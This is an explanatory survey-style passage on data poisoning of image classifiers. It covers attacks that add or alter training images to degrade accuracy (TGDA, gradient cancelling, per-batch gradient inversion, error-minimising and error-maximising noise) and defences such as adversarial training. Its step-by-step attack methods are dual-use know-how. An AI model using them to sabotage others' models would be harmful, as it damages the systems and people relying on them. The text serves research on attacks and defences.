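Suya and colleagues tested this on the truck and ship images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They took features from LeNet, a small early network, and from ResNet-18, a deeper one, at several stages of its training. The attacker could choose any feature values within the range of the clean data. Using the deeper network and training it longer both raised the ratios and reduced the damage from poisoning. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the damage.

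The networks' own training data included trucks and ships, which a defender with a new task can't count on. When Suya and colleagues removed these two classes from that data, the damage correlated with separation/spread at −0.66 and with separation/width at −0.90. Training ResNet-18 for longer still reduced the damage. These results support the idea that better features help, but they come from one pair of classes and a few versions of two networks.

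Pretrained features do not by themselves make a dataset resistant to poisoning. Dogfish uses them and has a clean error below 1%, but it was easier to poison than any of the digit pairs. It has more features than training photographs, and extra features can increase the width without separating the classes further. Suppose that noise in the training data leads a classifier to give 100 uninformative features a weight of 0.01 each, and that the feasible set lets each feature vary by 10. Together these features add 10 to the width, which is five times the distance between +1 and −1, the scores at which the hinge loss reaches zero for the two classes.

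The CIFAR-10 experiment also assumed that nobody had poisoned the pretrained network. But it gave the attacker an advantage by letting them set the features directly. A real attacker has to submit a photograph, and there may be no photograph that produces the most harmful combination of features.

### Limits of the theory

The two ratios can roughly rank datasets by vulnerability, but they can't predict how many points an attack will take off a model's accuracy. They are also measured along the learner's weight vector, so a dataset that is safe for one linear classifier may not be safe for another.

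The measured damage is only what known attacks achieve. Suya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best attack never gets weaker when the attacker may add more poison. On Enron, several of the attacks did less damage with more poison, so they can't have been optimal. The datasets that seem resistant might also be more vulnerable than these attacks show.

The Lethal Dose Conjecture, proposed in 2022, offers a more general explanation that covers targeted attacks on any learner. Suppose a dataset has N examples, and the most data-efficient learner needs n clean ones to classify a given test example correctly. Under the conjecture, the best defence can tolerate on the order of N/n poisoned examples. With 50,000 examples and n = 500, that would be 100 times an unknown constant.

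Suya and colleagues think the conjecture overstates the danger from availability attacks, because the poison in such an attack has to damage predictions on many test examples at once. The conjecture also allows the attacker to alter or delete existing data. The conjecture's n does not depend on the feasible set if the clean data stay the same, but the damage on MNIST-1-7 rose more than sixfold when the attacker could use brighter pixels. The conjecture does cover neural networks, for which Suya and colleagues have only preliminary results. These results suggest that separation and width also matter for neural networks, at least when similar networks are trained on different datasets.

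## Adding poisoned points to the training data of neural networks

The attacks on linear classifiers work because the loss is convex. An SVM has a single best solution for each training set, so an attacker can calculate how adding a poisoned point will change that solution. Neural networks lack this property, and the first attacks on them did very little damage. Newer attacks have done far more damage to similar networks with the same amount of poison, so the early attacks may have failed more because they were weak than because the networks were robust.

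### What changes when the loss is not convex

An influence-function calculation describes only one of a network's many minima, and a victim who trains from scratch may end up in another.

The calculation also takes a lot of computing power, because the Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a small image classifier with 1.6 million parameters, it would contain about 2.6 trillion numbers. An attacker who moves the poison in small steps needs the inverse of this matrix at every step. The inverse may not exist, since a network's loss is often flat in some directions.

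Large networks can also fit the poison without changing their other predictions much. In a linear spam filter, a higher weight for a word changes the score of every email that contains it, so fitting a poisoned email usually affects genuine ones. A network can bend its decision boundary around a mislabelled image and still classify similar images correctly. This is a particular problem for the min-max attack, which picks the points with the highest loss and relies on the victim model being unable to fit them without making more errors on clean data.

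### Differentiating through the training run

Muñoz-González and Wongrassamee (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, proposed a way to avoid the inverse Hessian. Their back-gradient attack treats the trained model as the result of a fixed number of training steps, each of the form

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇L(θ_t; D_c ∪ D_p)

where η is the step size. Every step is an ordinary calculation involving the poisoned points, so software can apply the chain rule to the whole sequence, from the last step back to the first. Storing the weights from every step would take a lot of memory, so the attack runs the training steps in reverse and reconstructs the earlier weights as it needs them.

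Following only a few training steps makes the estimate less accurate. Suppose the loss has constant curvature h in some direction, and the attacker follows k steps of size η from the trained model. The chain rule gives a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)^k of the response computed with the inverse Hessian. If ηh is 0.1, ten steps capture 65% of the response and fifty steps capture over 99%. In a flatter direction, where ηh is 0.001, ten steps capture only 1%. This error matters because poison can move the model furthest in flat directions.

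The attack can target any learner that trains by gradient descent, including classifiers with more than two classes. Muñoz-González and Wongrassamee also found that poisoned points made for one learning algorithm can harm others. But the attack optimises these points one at a time, so its running time grows with the number of points. The original experiments on digits used only 1,000 training images.

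### A game between attacker and victim

In 2022, Lu and colleagues described poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. This is the same bilevel problem as before, with the attacker as leader and the victim as follower.

Ordinary gradient ascent fails here, because the poison affects the validation loss only through the trained model, so the direct derivative is zero. The total derivative includes this indirect effect:

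dL(θ; D_val)/dD_p = −[∇_{D_p} ∇_θ L_train] · H⁻¹ · ∇_θ L(θ; D_val)

L_train is the average loss on the clean and poisoned data together, and H is its Hessian with respect to θ. The influence function gives the same expression.

Lu and colleagues avoid calculating H⁻¹ by solving Hv = ∇_θ L(θ; D_val) for the vector v. They use conjugate gradients, a standard method that only needs products of H with vectors. Software can compute each product in time proportional to the number of parameters, without storing H.

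They also avoid optimising the poisoned images one by one. A second neural network, the generator, takes clean images with their labels and returns altered images, which keep the same labels. The whole method, Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), works as follows:

1. The attacker trains the generator to reproduce clean images, and trains a copy of the victim's network on the clean data.
2. The generator turns a batch of clean images into poison.
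3. The attacker changes the generator's weights by one small step in the direction that raises the validation loss, according to the total derivative.
4. The attacker trains the copy of the victim's network for 20 steps on the clean data and the new poison.
5. After many repetitions of steps 2 to 4, the victim trains a new network from scratch on the clean data and the final poison.

The attacker optimises only the generator's weights, so the running time does not grow with ε. First training the generator to reproduce clean images keeps the poisoned points close to real images and strengthens the attack. Without this stage, the attack did less than half as much damage to both networks tested on MNIST.

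### The comparison at ε = 3%

Lu and colleagues tested the attacks on the full MNIST dataset, using 42,000 of the training images for training and the other 18,000 for validation. A poison fraction of 3% is therefore 1,260 images. They attacked logistic regression, a network with three fully connected layers, and a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The table shows how many percentage points test accuracy fell under each attack. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

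| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | CNN | Hours for the CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Min-max | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 | 63 |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 246 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 2,153 |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 75 |

The back-gradient attack ran for about 90 days and lowered the CNN's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. TGDA took three days and lowered it by 1.11 points, from 99.13% to 98.02%. This drop is still small, but it more than doubles the number of errors, from 87 to 198 in 10,000 test images.

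TGDA did more damage on CIFAR-10. At ε = 3%, it reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 94.95% to 89.41%. Label flips lowered accuracy by only 0.16 points, and MetaPoison, a method designed for targeted attacks, lowered it by 2.05 points. Lu and colleagues made TGDA practical for a network of this size by splitting the dataset into eight parts and running the attack on each separately, which took 162 hours on eight GPUs.

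They conclude that networks are robust to label flips. Even at ε = 100%, flips lower the accuracy of the two MNIST networks by only about 0.1 points. This is surprising if they used the same rule as in the main comparison, which gives all copies of a digit the same new label. Every image would then appear once with its correct label and, for most digits, once with a wrong one, so the network would have no way to learn which was correct.

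Lu and colleagues call the attack clean-label because the poison for the two networks looks much like ordinary digits. But the poison for logistic regression is visibly altered, and the method does not limit how much an image may change. Removing the 3% of training points with the highest loss reduced the damage to the CNN only from 1.11 to 1.10 points. Sever reduced it to 0.98, which Lu and colleagues describe as a significant effect, although most of the damage remained.

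Another experiment suggests that the attack is far from optimal. Poison prepared for a CNN lowered the accuracy of a victim's logistic regression model by 3.22 points, while poison prepared for logistic regression lowered it by only 2.79. An optimal attack would do at least as much damage when prepared for the victim's model as when prepared for a different one. Poison prepared for logistic regression also transferred poorly to the CNN, lowering its accuracy by only 0.27 points.

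### The size of the training set

Back-gradient had worked well on 1,000 MNIST images but had little effect on the full dataset. To investigate, Lu and colleagues ran it and the 2012 SVM attack on the digits 1 and 7 with training sets of different sizes, keeping ε at 3%. Both attacks became less effective as the training set grew, even though the number of poisoned points grew in proportion.

The class-average example doesn't explain the effect of dataset size, because a fixed ε moves an average by the same amount whether the class has 100 points or 100,000. Part of the damage in a small dataset probably comes from the shortage of clean data, as in the 2012 experiments. As the dataset grows, the clean images constrain the model in more directions. The search may also get worse with more points to optimise, so the experiment doesn't prove that large datasets are inherently safer.

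Lu and colleagues measured this effect for only two attacks on one pair of digits. Even so, the effect makes small experiments a poor guide to how a given percentage of poisoned data would affect a model trained on a large dataset. For attacks that plant a trigger, the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data.

### Which models poison can produce

TGDA changes a network's weights a lot without doing much damage. For the CNN on MNIST, it produced a relative weight change of 0.74 but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points. An attacker who could overwrite the weights directly could lower accuracy by 24.78 points with a relative change of only 0.5. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) asked whether poisoned data can produce models this harmful.

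Let θ be the model that the attacker wants, g_c the average gradient of the loss on the clean data at θ, and g_p the average gradient on the poison. Training can settle at θ only if the gradients cancel:

g_c + ε g_p = 0

For logistic regression with labels +1 and −1, the gradient of the loss at a point (x, y) is −yx/(1 + e^t), where t = y⟨θ,x⟩. Taking the inner product of the condition with θ turns it into an equation between single numbers:

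⟨θ, g_c⟩ = ε × average over the poison of t/(1 + e^t)

The expression t/(1 + e^t) can never exceed 0.278, a maximum that it reaches at t ≈ 1.28. The attacker therefore needs

ε ≥ ⟨θ, g_c⟩ / 0.278

The left-hand side, ⟨θ, g_c⟩, is positive when larger weights would raise the loss on the clean data. This happens when the model is confidently wrong about many clean points, since larger weights would make it even more confident in those errors. The clean data then pull the weights towards zero, so the poisoned points have to pull them outwards. A poisoned point that the model misclassifies also pulls inwards, and one that it classifies correctly with very high confidence exerts almost no pull. Only points that the model classifies correctly with moderate confidence pull outwards strongly, and moving them further away doesn't help.

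For two classes and unrestricted inputs, reaching this threshold is also sufficient. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because a poisoned point can contribute an arbitrarily large gradient to its loss in either direction. An attacker who can place points far enough away can therefore produce any target with any amount of poison.

In a test with four clusters of points in two dimensions, Lu and colleagues chose target models that misclassified every point. The attack reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 100% to 0%, but only once ε reached the calculated threshold.

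### What the threshold leaves open

Suppose a model classifies 80% of the clean points correctly with t = 2 and misclassifies the other 20% with t = −2. Then ⟨θ, g_c⟩ is 0.16, and the attacker needs ε of at least 58%. Halving all the weights changes t to 1 and −1 but leaves every prediction the same. ⟨θ, g_c⟩ falls to about −0.07, and there is no longer a minimum ε. A less confident model with the same errors is therefore much easier to reach. But with a small ε, the attacker may have to place the poison very far from the clean data, so the feasible set still matters.

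Lu and colleagues observed the same effect on MNIST. When they halved the target weights for logistic regression, the accuracy drop at ε = 3% rose from 23 to 44 points. The threshold limits only whether an attack can reach one particular set of weights, so it doesn't measure how much an attack can reduce accuracy.

For neural networks, the argument applies to the last layer, which is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute. The gradients for all the earlier layers must also cancel, so meeting the threshold is necessary but not sufficient. Even if all the gradients cancel, a new training run may converge to a different minimum.

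The limit also weakens with more classes. For ten classes, the constant rises from 0.278 to about 1.10, which makes the proven threshold about four times lower than for two classes. For the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the threshold is about 11 times lower. Lu and colleagues still report the two-class figure for all their models because they find it a better guide to when the attack succeeds.

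### Gradient cancelling

The attack that goes with this theory, gradient cancelling, refines the KKT attack. Lu and colleagues first make a harmful target by directly corrupting the weights of a trained network. They then take randomly chosen clean images and adjust the pixels, but not the labels, to minimise ‖g_c + ε g_p‖². The target stays fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to retrain the victim's model during the search.

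| Dataset and model | Damage done by the target | Damage at ε = 3% | Damage at ε = 100% | Two-class threshold | Proven threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.9 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 115% | 29% |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 20.0 | 6.1 | 12.1 | 248% | 63% |
| MNIST, CNN | 24.8 | 9.6 | 23.8 | 98% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 129% | 33% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.8 | 13.2 | 20.2 | 108% | 10% |

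Damage is in percentage points, and the proven thresholds are the two-class thresholds adjusted for the number of classes. At ε = 3%, which is below the proven threshold in every row, the attacker can't reach any of these targets exactly. The attack still did more than half of the damage that reaching the target would have done to both residual networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-34). An attacker can evidently do a lot of harm by aiming for a model that is out of reach, as Koh and colleagues had already found for linear classifiers.

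The MNIST figures overstate the damage a realistic attack would do, because the poisoned pixels could go outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues clipped them to that range, the damage to the CNN at ε = 3% fell from 9.6 to 5.9 points, and Sever reduced it to 4.4. They report clipped results only for MNIST, so the attack may also do less damage to the residual networks when its images are clipped.

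The attacker also knows the clean training data and the network's architecture, and every retraining run starts from the same random seed. A network can represent the same classifier with many different sets of weights, for instance by reordering its hidden units. Poisoned points designed for one set of weights may therefore work less well against a victim whose training starts from a different seed.

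One experiment shows that gradient cancelling also misses effective poison. Lu and colleagues targeted a logistic-regression model that TGDA had produced at ε = 100%, with a loss of 8.97 points of accuracy. With the same amount of poison, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by only 5.53 points. The paper's threshold for reaching this target is 233%, but TGDA had reached it with 100%. If the victim's training had come close to its minimum, the two-class formula must overstate how much poison an attacker needs when there are ten classes.

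### New poison at every training step

The attacks above prepare all the poison before the victim starts training. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers an attacker who can add new poisoned images to every batch. This attacker can see the network's current weights and knows how the victim updates them. The attacker can't see the clean images in the batch, but has other images from the same distribution.

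The idea comes from distributed learning, where many machines calculate gradients and a server combines them. A malicious machine can send any vector in place of a gradient, and researchers have long known that this can ruin the model. An attacker who can only submit images has less freedom, because the victim calculates the gradients. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the CNN in these experiments has 1.6 million parameters, so most vectors with one entry per parameter are not the gradient of any image.

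Bouaziz and colleagues therefore look for images whose gradients come as close as possible to a malicious one. Earlier work had used a similar search to reconstruct people's private training images from their gradients. The most successful version imitates an attack known as Little is Enough, which sends

g_attack = g_mean − zσ

where g_mean is the average clean gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the clean gradients, calculated separately for each parameter. The attacker chooses the number z that changes the combined update most. Because the malicious gradient differs from the average by an amount related to the normal variation, it can be hard for a defence to recognise.

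Three of four training runs with plain gradient descent diverged when poisoned images made up 1% of each batch, although every poisoned image was a valid CIFAR-10 input. A network trained on clean data was about 65% accurate, and guessing gives 10%. Bouaziz and colleagues call their attack the first availability attack on a neural network through data poisoning, but they reserve the term for attacks that make a model useless. TGDA counts as an availability attack under the broader definition.

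The result depends heavily on how the victim trains the model. Adam, a common training method that rescales the gradients before each step, kept the CNN from collapsing. Even with 20% poison in each batch, the CNN's best validation accuracy fell only from 67% to 61–63%, though it took 17 to 34 epochs (passes through the data) to reach its best instead of 4. A small vision transformer trained with Adam collapsed under two other versions of the attack, but only with more poison.

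MultiKrum, a defence that discards gradients far from the others, made training more robust overall. However, it kept about 90% of the poisoned images in the Little is Enough attack, which still drastically reduced accuracy with 5% poison. Keeping the weights from the epoch with the best validation accuracy also limited the damage. Restricting the poison to images close to real ones made the attack weaker, so the results for arbitrary valid images don't apply to clean-label poisoning.

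The 1% figure understates how many poisoned images the attacker uses, because they make new ones for every batch. Over the full 50 epochs, they would submit about half as many different images as the clean training set contains. The attacker can also adapt the poison to every change in the weights. The reachability threshold concerns a fixed training set, so it does not apply here, and the training run may never settle.

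Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that their threat model is impractical for now. Participants in federated learning receive the current weights, but they usually send back model updates, so they could send malicious updates directly without turning them into images.

### Robust networks or weak attacks

At ε = 3%, the damage from the best attack on a CNN trained on MNIST rose from 0.09 points with back-gradient to 1.11 with TGDA and 5.9 with gradient cancelling and valid images. Because the networks were of the same kind and had the same clean accuracy, the early figures mostly reflected the quality of the attacks. In the two cases described, a method missed poison that another method or another choice of model had found, which suggests that even the newer attacks could be improved.

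Networks may still be somewhat more robust than linear classifiers. On MNIST, gradient cancelling with valid images lowered accuracy by 11.3 points for logistic regression, 3.3 for the three-layer network and 5.9 for the CNN. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the target for logistic regression was about three times as harmful as the targets for the networks. Linear classifiers are also unusually resistant to poisoning on MNIST, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lost far more accuracy than either MNIST network.

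There is stronger evidence that the attacks are weak than that the networks are robust. In the strongest results, the attacker knows the clean training data and the architecture, or watches the weights change during training. These results don't show that an outsider who knows little about the victim could do similar damage. Small measured losses are more plausible without that knowledge, but they don't establish a limit on the damage a better attack could do.

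## Small changes to every training image

An attacker who can alter the training images can do much more damage than one who can only add poisoned points to clean data, even if every label stays correct and the changes are too small to see. On CIFAR-10, such changes have reduced the test accuracy of ResNet-18 from about 95% to 6%, which is worse than guessing. The best attack that only added points lowered the same network's accuracy by 14 percentage points at ε = 3%.

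The attack is the usual bilevel problem, except that the attacker chooses a small change δᵢ to each training image xᵢ instead of adding points. The victim then trains on the altered images xᵢ + δᵢ. The changes are usually limited to 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel.

An outsider can rarely alter a whole training set, but the owner of the pictures can do it easily before publishing them. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, consider a person who adds noise to selfies before uploading them, so that nobody can train a useful model on the uploaded versions. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, have a social media company in mind. It could alter its users' pictures before displaying them and keep the originals to train its own models. (Nightshade, a tool that artists can use against image generators, has a similar purpose.)

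Papers on this subject often call the owner the "defender" and the person who trains on the pictures the "attacker". This reverses the usual roles, so "owner" and "scraper" are clearer terms.

### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

Huang and colleagues avoid the bilevel problem by choosing noise that makes the training loss as small as possible:

minimise over θ and δ₁, …, δₙ: Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

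Error-minimising noise sabotages a network by helping it to fit its training data. As in logistic regression, the gradient for an example is almost zero once the model gives the correct label a probability p close to 1. The gradient for an image with p = 0.5 is about 500 times as large as for one with p = 0.999. Noise that brings p close to 1 therefore leaves the network almost nothing to learn from the picture.

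To make the noise, the owner trains a network for a few steps on the altered images, then adjusts each image's noise to lower the loss further, clipping the noise to the perturbation bound. The owner repeats both stages until the network makes very few errors on the altered images. The noise can differ for each image or be the same for all images of a class.

Huang and colleagues added noise to every CIFAR-10 training image and trained a new ResNet-18 on the altered images. The model's accuracy on clean test images was 19.9% with separate noise for each image and 16.4% with one pattern per class, compared with about 95% after training on clean images. The noise also reduced the accuracy of other architectures. DenseNet-121, for example, reached only 20.3% when trained on images with noise generated using ResNet-18.

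Small gradients can't be the whole explanation. The scraper's network starts from random weights, so its loss on the altered images isn't close to zero until it has learned how the noise relates to the labels.

### Noise with features of the wrong class

Fowl and colleagues do the opposite. They train a network on clean images, fix its weights at θ*, and look for noise that makes this network's loss as large as possible:

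maximise over δ₁, …, δₙ: Σᵢ ℓ(θ*; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

The results are adversarial examples, images with small changes that cause a trained network to misclassify them. People normally use them to fool a finished model, but here they become training data and keep their original, correct labels. A second version steers each class towards a chosen wrong class g(y), for instance all dogs towards "cat":

minimise over δ₁, …, δₙ: Σᵢ ℓ(θ*; xᵢ + δᵢ, g(yᵢ))

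On CIFAR-10, the first version reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.6% to 6.3%, and the second reduced it to 7.3%. The second was far stronger on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. It reduced accuracy there from 66.6% to 1.5%, while the first version reduced it to 36.6%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that, with so many classes, the first version pushes most images towards the same few wrong classes. The added features then wouldn't help a network predict the labels, so it wouldn't learn to use them.

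Fowl and colleagues argue that the damage occurs because a dog picture altered towards "cat" contains faint patterns that networks use to recognise cats. A new network learns to associate these patterns with the label "dog", and later classifies clean cats as dogs. Two results support this. Networks trained on the altered images confused the same pairs of classes that the owner had chosen. And when the researchers replaced the correct labels with the wrong ones that the original network gave to the altered images, test accuracy rose from 6.3% to 75.7%. The altered images evidently contained plenty of useful information about classes other than their own.

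Unlike error-minimising noise, this noise is meant to give the network something to learn. The poisoned ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly, but only 6.2% of the same images without the noise.

Huang and colleagues had also tried error-maximising noise on each image and reported that it could not stop a network from learning. The difference probably comes from how many steps each team used to optimise the noise. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* that adversarial examples made with 20 optimisation steps, as in Huang and colleagues' test, fail as poison, while those made with 250 steps succeed.

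### When some of the images stay clean

Accuracy recovers quickly if the scraper also has clean images. The table shows Huang and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where each altered image has its own error-minimising noise.

| Share of images altered | Accuracy from the clean images alone | Accuracy from clean and altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| 40% | 92.6% | 93.1% |
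| 60% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| 100% | – | 19.9% |

Error-maximising noise gave a similar result. When Fowl and colleagues altered 90% of the images, the network reached 85.3% accuracy, compared with 82.3% when it was trained on only the unaltered images. When they altered half of the images, it reached 92.2%, compared with 92.5% on only the unaltered half. Liu and colleagues describe it as a basic property of unlearnable examples that they cannot substantially reduce accuracy when only part of the dataset is altered.

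The method therefore fails as an availability attack unless the attacker controls nearly all the data. It works fairly well for an owner who only wants to make their own pictures useless to the scraper. In the row for 80%, the altered images add 2.6 points to the accuracy, about a quarter of the roughly 10.7 points the same images would have added without noise.

The owner can do better by altering every example of one class. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, tested error-minimising noise on a single CIFAR-10 class. The network then correctly classified 2.4% of the clean test images in that class and 94.6% of those in the other nine. Few owners could do this for a class like "cat", since other people will keep publishing clean pictures of cats. But in face recognition each person is a class, so one person could alter every image in their own class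 without anyone else's help.

Huang and colleagues tried this on WebFace, a dataset of photos of 10,575 people. They altered the training photos of 50 people, and the trained model identified these people in clean test photos only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues reduced the 16% to 8% with error-maximising noise. Anyone using this protection has to alter every photo of themselves that a scraper might find, because the model can still learn their face from any clean ones.

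The protection was much weaker against face verification, where a system decides whether two photos show the same person. Such a system doesn't need the person in its training data, because it can learn which facial features matter from other people. Huang and colleagues found that verification still worked well for the 50 protected people. Its accuracy dropped almost to the level of guessing only when they altered everyone's photos in the dataset.

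### The shortcut explanation

Error-minimising and error-maximising noise start from opposite ideas, but both make the trained network perform badly, so they may have something in common. Yu and colleagues subtracted the clean images from the altered ones, gave each noise pattern the label of its image, and trained a linear classifier on the noise alone. The classifier fitted error-minimising noise, noise from two other methods, and class-targeted error-maximising noise with 100% accuracy. It reached 91.5% on untargeted error-maximising noise. On the clean images, a linear classifier reached only 49.9%.

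Researchers concluded that the noise acts as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in later use. Grass in the background of cow photographs is one example. Once a network can predict every label from the noise, training teaches it little about what a cow looks like, so it does poorly on clean test images, which don't contain the noise.

Successful noise is linearly separable, and to test whether this is why it works, Yu and colleagues made artificial noise that is linearly separable but otherwise unrelated to the images. They gave each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around each corner, turned every coordinate into an 8 × 8 patch of pixels, and scaled the result down until it was hard to see. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise had a test accuracy of 13.5%. The noise took less than three seconds to make, while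 error-minimising noise took about an hour.

An older observation about random noise fits the same explanation. Adding separate random noise to each image is nearly harmless, and Fowl and colleagues' network still reached 90.5% accuracy with it. If every image of a class gets the same random pattern, the noise predicts the label and accuracy falls to about 10%.

Yu and colleagues call linear separability a sufficient condition, but one of their experiments contradicts this. When they left out the patches, the noise was still linearly separable, yet test accuracy stayed high. They had trained with random crops and flips, which shift and mirror the images and apparently destroy the effect of fine-grained noise. A useful shortcut has to be easy to learn and robust to whatever the scraper does to the images during training.

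### Noise that a linear classifier cannot separate

Linear separability isn't necessary either. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, made noise in which each pixel depends on its neighbours. They fill the first two rows and columns with random numbers, then slide a 3 × 3 window across the image and calculate the last pixel in the window from the other eight:

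x_t = β₁x_{t−1} + β₂x_{t−2} + … + β₈x_{t−8}

Each class has its own weights β, with a separate set for each colour channel. Two images of the same class get different noise because their random starting values differ, but the noise in both follows the same rule.

A small filter can detect the rule. It multiplies the eight earlier pixels by their β values, multiplies the last pixel by −1, and adds the results. The sum is zero at every position in noise made with those weights and generally nonzero in other noise. Convolutional networks consist largely of small filters that slide across the image, so they can easily classify this noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues prove that such a filter exists and set the weights of a three-layer network by hand to separate the classes perfectly.

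In a later paper, *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) report that a linear classifier, which has no sliding filters, fitted this noise with only 39.6% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for clean CIFAR-10 images. The noise is therefore harder for a linear classifier to learn than the images are, yet it still reduced ResNet-18's test accuracy to 13.8%. This shows that what counts as "easy" depends on the network, but it doesn't refute the general idea of a shortcut.

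Networks also don't always learn the shortcut first. Test accuracy rises early in training and then collapses when the added noise is autoregressive or is one random pattern per class. A scraper with a few clean test images could notice the peak and stop training there. With Yu and colleagues' artificial noise, test accuracy was low throughout training.

Linear noise remains the cheapest option for an owner. Liu and colleagues make it with nothing but a linear classifier f, which they first train on the clean images. They then choose the noise for each image to

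minimise over δ: 0.9 × CE(f(δ), y) + 0.1 × KL(f(x − δ), uniform)

and publish x − δ. The first term is the cross-entropy loss of f on the noise alone, so minimising it makes the noise a strong signal for the label. The second measures how far the prediction for the published image is from giving every class the same probability, so minimising it hides the features that a linear classifier could use in the picture itself. This takes less than one minute on a GPU for CIFAR-10 and reduces the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 92.1% to 12.8%.

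Liu and colleagues also report that networks trained on their noise, or on several older kinds, behave more like linear classifiers than networks trained on clean data do. They propose that this explains how the noise works. It is less clear how this explanation would apply to autoregressive noise, which a linear classifier can barely separate by class.

### What a network learns anyway

A network trained on altered images can learn some useful features of the originals as well as the shortcut. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by freezing all layers except the last, which they retrained on 5,000 clean images. Networks trained on class-targeted error-maximising noise then reached up to 70.0% accuracy, and those trained on autoregressive noise reached up to 58.7%, compared with 36.0% for a network with random weights. Accuracy was lower with error-minimising noise, at 39.6% when each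 image had its own noise and 34.1%, slightly worse than random weights, when each class shared one pattern.

They take this as a warning against relying on such noise for privacy, since low test accuracy doesn't prove that the network has learned nothing from the pictures. The warning seems justified, but the experiment does not give scrapers a practical method. Five thousand images are a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, and Fowl and colleagues got 82.3% accuracy by training a network on that many clean images alone, so a scraper who had them would do better to ignore the altered pictures.

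### Adversarial training

The most general countermeasure is adversarial training, which exploits the bound on the owner's perturbation. At every training step, the scraper changes each scraped image, within a fixed bound r, to raise the network's current loss, then trains on the changed image. The network must therefore learn to give the same label to every image within r of the scraped one.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove that this limits the damage. If the owner has moved a picture by no more than r, then the original lies within r of the published version. The loss on the original therefore can't exceed the worst loss in that neighbourhood:

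ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) ≤ max over u of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ + u, yᵢ), with every entry of u between −r and r

Adversarial training minimises the average of the right-hand side, which is an upper bound on the loss for the clean images. The bound holds however the owner chose the noise, as long as the changes are no larger than r. If r is much larger than the changes, the bound is of little use because the right-hand side is high for any network.

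Tao and colleagues also study a model with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, in which each feature follows a bell curve. One strong feature has an average equal to the label y, and many weak features have an average of ηy for some small η. Suppose there are 400 weak features with η = 0.1, every feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the owner may move each feature by 0.2. The best classifier weights every feature by its average and is right 98.7% of the time.

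An owner who wants a classifier to learn wrong associations moves the weak features from 0.1y to −0.1y. A classifier trained on these data gives the weak features negative weights and is right only 9% of the time on clean data. Adversarial training with r = 0.2 produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature, because a change of 0.2 is enough to reverse the weak ones. This classifier is right 84% of the time.

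The owner can also strengthen the weak features, from 0.1y to 0.3y, which resembles adding error-minimising noise. Tao and colleagues prove that this also does harm, but always less than reversing the features. Here, accuracy falls only from 98.7% to 98.4%. If the owner moves the weak features by 2η, accuracy can't fall by more than about 3.5 points, whatever the values of η, the standard deviation and the number of weak features. Actual error-minimising noise lowers a network's accuracy by about 75 points, so the model leaves out something important. Perhaps the difference is that actual noise adds patterns that clean images don't contain, while the strengthened features in the model are still useful at test time.

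Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared countermeasures on CIFAR-10 in 2023. The table gives the test accuracy of ResNet-18 for some of their datasets.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.4% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| Error-minimising noise, per image | 24.6% | 85.6% | 65.2% |
| Error-minimising noise, per class | 14.5% | 85.6% | 90.0% |
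| Error-maximising noise, class-targeted | 8.0% | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| Artificial separable noise | 25.8% | 86.2% | 88.0% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.8% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| One altered pixel | 15.4% | 11.8% | 87.9% |

Adversarial training recovers almost all the accuracy it reaches on clean data, with one exception. In the last row, the owner changes a single pixel by any amount, in the same place for every image of a class. The theorem doesn't apply to this change because it isn't within 8/255.

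Even when the countermeasure works, it takes a lot of computation and reduces accuracy on clean data. Accuracy falls by 7 points on CIFAR-10, and Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.1% to 47.9% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. An owner might be satisfied with forcing a scraper to accept these drawbacks.

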